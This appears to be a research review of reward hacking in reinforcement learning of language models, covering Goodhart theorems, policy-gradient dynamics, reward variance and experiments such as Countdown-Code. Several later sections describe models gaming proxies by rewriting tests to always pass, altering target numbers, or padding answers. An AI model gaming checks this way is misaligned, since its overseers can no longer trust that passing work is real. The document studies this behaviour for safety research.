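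It is hard to decide which outputs the experts should judge. The angle weights every state-action pair equally. In a language model, nearly all of those pairs occur in strings of random tokens, so the angle depends almost entirely on how the two rewards treat gibberish. Having experts judge answers from the base policy measures agreement on ordinary text, which is a different quantity from the angle. The correlation in the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues is better in this respect because it weights outputs by how often the base policy produces them.

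One reader of the forum post by Karwowski and colleagues objected that Goodhart's law concerns "generalization, not approximation". If a proxy is within ε of the true reward everywhere, the policy that maximises the proxy achieves a true reward within 2ε of the best possible. In the classic failures, such as the bounty on cobras, the proxy is close only in familiar situations and completely wrong in new ones, a case that a bound on the angle rules out by assumption.

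One of the paper's authors replied that the equal weighting was meant to capture this. Two rewards that agree on familiar behaviour but disagree elsewhere have a large angle between them, so the theorem gives no guarantee about them. The author also conceded that equal weighting is far from any distribution met in practice, and that the quantities the method needs are hard to approximate. The reply defends the theorem but doesn't help an engineer estimate the angle.

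### What still holds for a network

True reward is linear over the polytope for every network, however it was trained. If a company served half its users with the base policy and half with the final one, the average true reward would be exactly halfway between the two policies' rewards. Along a straight line between two policies in the polytope, true reward can only rise, fall or stay constant. If it rises and then falls during a training run, the run's path through the polytope must have bent. Causes of bending include the polytope's faces, the softmax and shared parameters.

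Theorem 1 also still holds, because it compares two policies regardless of how the optimiser got from one to the other. An engineer could apply it to successive saved versions of a network. If every step passes the test, no true reward within the assumed angle declines from one version to the next. Karwowski and colleagues point out that if an optimiser's gains per unit of distance go up and down, the stopping point is worse than it could have been, but the protection against a decline remains.

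For a language model, unfortunately, this protection would allow almost no training. Suppose the model effectively chooses among three tokens at each of the 256 positions, so that about 10^122 answers hold nearly all of the probability. Training that moves probability among those answers changes only a minute share of the 10^1,203 coordinates, while the proxy reward varies over all of them. If scores vary about as much among gibberish as among ordinary answers, the cosine of the angle between the training step and the proxy's direction is at most about

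√(10^122 / 10^1,203) ≈ 10^−540.

The rule allows a step only if this cosine is at least sin(θ), so it would halt training at once unless the proxy and the true reward were practically identical on every possible string. A reader of the forum post guessed that the rule would stop "so early as to be useless". That looks right for language models, but the average losses of 10% to 44% show that it was too pessimistic for the small environments.

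Later work still uses the occupancy measure but drops the angle and the assumption about the path. Liu and colleagues, for example, derive a policy gradient with a correction term that penalises moving away from a reference policy's occupancy measure. Researchers can estimate this penalty by running the policy many times, without computing the polytope.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether any weight on the penalty would rank a policy trained on the true reward above two other policies in small grid environments. One of the others was a safe policy trained earlier and then frozen, and the other was trained on a flawed reward until it learned to hack that reward. Each policy's occupancy measure was estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes.

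A suitable weight for the distance penalty may not exist. Suppose the safe, good and hacking policies earn proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 5, and lie at distances of 0, 0.5 and 1 from the safe policy's occupancy measure. The good policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below 2, and beats the hacking one only if the weight is above 6, so no weight satisfies both conditions. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* reports that in many cases no suitable weight existed, because any penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement.

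## Does gradient training find the policies that the theorems describe?

Several of the theorems, such as Kwa and colleagues' existence result, describe a policy but not how an optimiser would reach it. If only one in a billion of the base policy's answers is of the kind that such a policy exploits, a training run that samples ten million answers has about a 1% chance of containing one. The run would need nearly 700 million samples for a 50% chance.

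Theorems are least informative about training when they cover every possible policy. According to Aouad and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues (2022) define unhackable rewards and find the definition very restrictive. Outside trivial cases, the proxy and the true reward must rank all policies in the same order. A single pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently breaks this condition, even if no training run would ever produce either policy. Nearly every real proxy will fail this test, so an engineer learns little about a particular run from a failure.

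Marklund and colleagues (2026) study an optimiser instead. As Aouad and colleagues describe it, an agent selects from a very large set of possible outcomes to maximise an objective defined on those outcomes, and its performance is catastrophic with high probability. The model assumes that the agent already optimises its objective, so although the result sounds closer to a forecast, it may not cover a network that training has moved only part of the way towards its proxy's optimum. Finding out which policies training reaches requires analysing the updates themselves.

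### Which errors does a policy gradient act on?

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts a proxy's errors by their effect on the true reward during policy-gradient training. The analysis uses the logit formula given earlier. If outputs share no features and every feature vector has length 1, the spillover between outputs disappears, and the logit of an output y changes at the rate

π(y) · A(y),

where A(y) is the proxy reward of y minus the policy's current average. Time in this formula is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, for very small updates.

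Gradient training is slow to raise the probability of an output that the policy almost never produces, even if that output scores high. Suppose one output scores 1, and a great many others, each improbable, score 0. The high-scoring output takes about 13 units of time to reach a probability of 50% if it starts at 10%, but about a billion units if it starts at one in a billion. This holds even with exact gradients, which account for every output, whether or not it is sampled.

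The table lists the kinds of error that the analysis distinguishes. "Average" means the base policy's average proxy reward.

| Effect on true reward | Error in the proxy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad output scores above the best one | Maximising the proxy can lead to reward hacking |
| Harmful | A bad output scores above the average but below the best one, and starts out more likely than the best one | The policy stalls near the bad output |
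| Benign | An output has the wrong score, but the score is below the average | Training generally pushes the output down anyway |
| Benign | An improbable output has the wrong score | Its low probability makes its effect on the updates tiny |
| Beneficial | A mediocre output scores low, and starts out more likely than the best one | The policy no longer stalls near the mediocre output |

Scoring an output below average does harm, however, if that output is actually the best one. Spillover can also make a low-scoring output more likely if it shares features with outputs that score well.

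Proposition 2 of the same work makes the claim about improbable outputs exact. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set of outputs Z. Compare a run on the proxy with a run on the true reward from the same start. Up to time T, the two policies never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of outputs, as long as the base policy's probability of Z is at most

2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

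where Δ is the largest error and B is the length of the longest feature vector.

With B = 1, a largest error of 2 and a tolerance ε of 0.01, the outputs in Z must start below about 5 in ten million for the guarantee to hold until time 1, and below about 2 in a hundred billion for it to hold until time 2. Each further unit of time divides the limit by about 22,000.

Very little training happens in one unit of time, since no logit can change by more than 1 in this setting, so the guarantee weakens before the policy has moved far. It weakens this quickly because it also covers networks in which spillover makes improbable outputs more likely. Without spillover, rarity protects for much longer (a billion units of time in the example). How long rarity protects a real run therefore depends mainly on how the network's outputs share features.

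This theory itself assumes a linear softmax policy (the simplified kind with fixed features described earlier), exact gradients, a single prompt, and rewards between −1 and 1. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* acknowledges that the first three are simplifications and relies on experiments with real language models to show that the conclusions also hold for them.

The limit on rewards excludes the cases covered by the theorems on heavy-tailed error. If scores can be enormous, a large A(y) can make up for a small π(y). A string with a probability of one in a million and a score of a million gets a push of about 1. That is stronger than the push on any output the policy has begun to favour when scores lie between −1 and 1.

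Even then, the far tail may matter little at first. In the earlier example with a tail of x^(−3), scores above 1,000 together contribute only 0.0000015 to the average score of 1.5, so they have almost no effect on the first exact-gradient update. With sampled gradients, a run would usually go a long time before drawing such a score, which would then dominate an update.

### Stalling near a mediocre output

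The main theorem of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* explains how an error can help. The theorem assumes one best output, one mediocre output and a group of bad ones, none of which share features. The best output starts with a small probability p, and the mediocre one is far more likely at the start.

If training uses the true reward, the mediocre output's logit rises faster at first because its probability is much higher, and the best output becomes less likely than it was at the start. Once nearly every output is the mediocre one, nearly every output gets the same reward, so the gradient almost vanishes. Training takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13) to get close to the best possible reward.

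If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest score, the policy moves directly towards the best output and takes at most a constant times 1/p to get there. As p shrinks, the difference between this time and the time needed under the true reward grows without limit, so training on a flawed proxy can raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

The constants in these bounds are so far apart that the proof covers only extreme cases. For example, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a target within 0.1 of the best reward, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound only if p is below about 10^−78. One exact long answer can have a probability that low, but a recognisable kind of answer rarely does.

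Simulations are better evidence of what happens at ordinary probabilities. They used the same three rewards, with the mediocre output starting at a probability of 50% and the best output at 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there, and the stall lasted longer when the best output started at a lower probability. Giving the mediocre output a score of −1 removed the stall. The pattern was similar with sampled gradients.

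If the best and mediocre outputs have opposing features, the stall lasts longer, and the policy may never reach the best output. If their features are similar, making the mediocre output more likely also makes the best one more likely. If the features are extremely similar, the policy may need the mediocre output's reward to reach the best one.

The same problem arises with partial credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to follow two instructions at once, for example to start with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When the model got half credit for following one instruction, it could end up learning only the easier one. When it got credit only for following both, it learned both in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. The researchers attribute this variation to whether the model produced fully correct answers often enough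 during training. Results differed for other pairs of instructions, and with partial credit the model quickly learned both instructions in some pairs that started out unequal.

### When stalling protects the true reward

Stalling can also delay the effects of Goodhart's law. In the earlier three-action example, the proxy reward is (1, 0.9, 0) and the true reward is (0.2, 1, 0). The first action has a slightly higher proxy reward than the second, but the second has the highest true reward.

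Suppose the policy starts at probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, with a separate parameter for each action. The average proxy reward is 0.59, so the three logits change at initial rates of about

- 0.05 × 0.41 = 0.02 for the first action
- 0.60 × 0.31 = 0.19 for the second
- 0.35 × (−0.59) = −0.21 for the third.

The first action has the higher score, but the second gets a push nine times as strong because the policy already chooses it so often. Integrating the equations numerically gives the following path.

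| Time (approximate) | Probabilities of the three actions | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.02, 0.94, 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 350 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 960 | 0.06, 0.94, 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1,080 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Limit | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The true reward stays at 0.95 or higher for more than 900 units of time, then collapses in little more than 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, as in the simulations of stalling, the collapse comes after about 10,000 updates. An engineer who stopped after 5,000 updates would see a proxy that had worked almost perfectly. Training still converges to the proxy's optimum, so a theorem about the limit or the optimal policy is correct but misleading about most of the run.

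From the same start, steepest ascent over the polytope reaches the edge at action probabilities of about 0.25, 0.75 and 0, where the true reward is 0.80, and then turns towards the first action. The policy gradient gets much closer to the action with the highest true reward because it multiplies each action's update by that action's current probability.

That multiplication favors the actions the base policy already takes often, whether they are good or bad. If the first two starting probabilities were swapped, the policy would go almost directly to the first action, and its true reward would never rise much above 0.2. The rewards, their errors and the angle between them would not change.

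### How fast does a proxy move the policy?

A proxy can cause a decline only if it moves the policy, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that some proxies hardly do. They measure the reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy's scores over answers that the current policy gives to a prompt. Their Theorem 1 says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times

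(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is averaged over training prompts for the base policy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to the true reward as well as the proxy reward, and it covers any network that chooses tokens through a softmax, though it still assumes exact gradients.

The proof starts from the known fact that the gradient is small when the answers a policy usually gives all score about the same. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small, which prevents this.

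Reward variance is separate from ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Their Theorem 2 shows that training on a perfectly accurate proxy can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training on a proxy that gets almost every ranking wrong can raise it quickly. Training on the accurate proxy is slow when it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, because its reward variance is then low. For best-of-n, by contrast, a proxy that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal.

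To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and treated ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They built five ordinary proxies and put all rewards on the same overall scale. They also made a proxy that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
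| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.26 | 100% |
| Same ranking as the true reward, smaller differences | 0.11 | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the gain in true reward. These figures come from a handful of rewards, including one that the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy usually reduces the gain in true reward.

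Training on a proxy also raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, but only for the first couple of passes. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes declined. Engineers commonly train on a reward model for only a few passes, which helps explain how a proxy that is bad in the limit can still be good in practice.

High variance doesn't guarantee fast training either, because the theorem gives only a minimum time. The gibberish in the earlier toy case supplies most of the proxy's variance, but a run of ordinary length would almost certainly never sample it. The slow runs in the stalling theorem also start with more variance than the fast ones, but their variance collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre output.

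### One reward model, four starting models

If the effect of an error depends on the policy, the same reward model should work well for one network and badly for another. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tests this prediction. The researchers trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, with three runs for each of the 52 combinations, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. Each run sampled about 78,000 answers and had a small KL penalty.

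The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model affected the four networks very differently. Its ranking accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, slightly above the middle of the group.

| Network before training | Change in true reward with InternLM2 | Range for the other 12 reward models | Share of answers that a GPT judge preferred after InternLM2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | +0.212 to +0.275 | 63% |
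| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | +0.238 to +0.374 | 70% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | +2.011 to +2.257 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | +0.348 to +0.457 | 1% |

InternLM2 was the best of the 13 reward models for training OLMo. When it was used to train the smaller Llama model, the GPT judge almost never preferred the trained model's answers, so no property of the reward model alone can explain both results.

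The runs that collapsed must have exploited outputs that were fairly common at the start or became common through updates on other answers. An output with an initial probability of one in a billion has less than a one in ten thousand chance of appearing in a sample of 78,000 answers.

The researchers then used the theory to try to predict the gain in true reward. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking as a mistake, but their harm-aware version ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average, since training wouldn't favour those answers. The harm-aware version usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings.

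The harm-aware score would not have predicted the worst collapse. For the smaller Llama model, InternLM2 scored 85.0%, again in the middle of the group. Giving less weight to improbable answers, as the theory would suggest, didn't consistently help either. On a separate benchmark of reward models, accuracy predicted the gains even less well. The theory identifies ways an error can do harm, but engineers can't yet use it to decide which reward model to avoid.

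### Rare strings and common strategies

The argument from rarity applies to exact outputs, but a network can learn a habit that affects many outputs. Suppose a single parameter raises the probability of one word wherever it could appear. If training makes each use of the word 2.8 times as likely, an answer with 20 extra uses becomes about a billion times as likely relative to an answer with none. Training can do this without ever sampling the answer with 20 extra uses, as long as it samples answers with one or two and those score slightly better.

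This is roughly how the earlier experiment that rewarded the word "the" went wrong, and Sahoo and Shenk's model probably learned to pad its answers the same way.

A hack can also be common from the start even if each way of writing it is rare. For example, a model can make its program pass a test by replacing the test with one that always passes. The variable names, comments and reasoning can vary, so each exact answer may have a probability below 10^−50 while one answer in a hundred uses the hack. Training depends on the hack's total probability, as long as the network represents the different versions in a shared way.

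*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this starting probability matters. The model has to combine given numbers into a target number by arithmetic. It receives the problem and the test in separate files and returns both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. The model can therefore hack the proxy by rewriting the test or by changing the problem to an easier one.

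Eight instruction-tuned models were first trained directly on the proxy. A loophole that gave full marks for no work was open to all eight throughout training, but only two learned to exploit it. The others got better at the real task.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They kept every solution that passed the returned test, a common way to filter such data, so about 1.2% of the examples were hacks. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked, but several began to exploit the proxy within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended with hacking rates above 96%.

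Fine-tuning changed more than the models' exposure to hacks, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Khalifa and colleagues came closer in a further experiment, in which they gave three smaller models 2,000 examples each and varied only the share of hacks.

| Model | Final hacking rate with 5% hacks in the examples | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
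| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |

A higher share of hacking examples made hacking start earlier in all three models and raised the final hacking rate in two. The examples also seem to affect which hack a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had learned to hack without examples, changed the target number instead.

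Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, repeated the fine-tuning with Qwen3-8B and measured a hacking rate of 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Plain training on the proxy then led the model to replace the test with a trivial one in most of its answers. They note that the fine-tuning makes the model explore hacks more consistently. At 4.7%, a group of eight answers contains at least one hack about a third of the time, so the policy gradient can compare hacks with honest attempts from the start.

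Raising the hacking rate from 4.7% to 96% requires a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats, if the relative probabilities within each kind of answer stay the same. Starting from one in a billion, it would take nearly 20 nats. If a model already hacks sometimes, training can therefore find the hack more easily, and a KL penalty does less to prevent it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar result in the same environment, with hacks making up 10% of its demonstrations. The model quickly learned the exploit when trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy alone, while adding a reward learned from the demonstrations kept hacking minimal.

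None of these failures requires a heavy tail, since both rewards are always 0 or 1. The error is 1 for a successful hack and 0 for an honest solution, so it depends on the true reward. After training on the arithmetic puzzles, models also hacked more on ordinary programming benchmarks outside the training data, according to an AI judge. One would expect this if the updates had strengthened a general strategy through shared parameters.

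More capable models may hack without demonstrations. The hacks in the examples came from o4-mini, which sometimes hacked this environment when it couldn't find a solution, though nobody had trained it to do so. A model that can infer how its answers will be scored can use that information to produce hacks far more often than random variation would. Ward and colleagues write that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable.

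However, size alone is a poor predictor of whether a model will hack. A 3-billion-parameter model found a hack without help when several larger ones didn't, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked even after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes also supports this. To judge whether a hack's rarity protects a given training run, engineers would do better to measure how often the starting model already uses each hack they can think of, although this misses hacks they haven't thought of.
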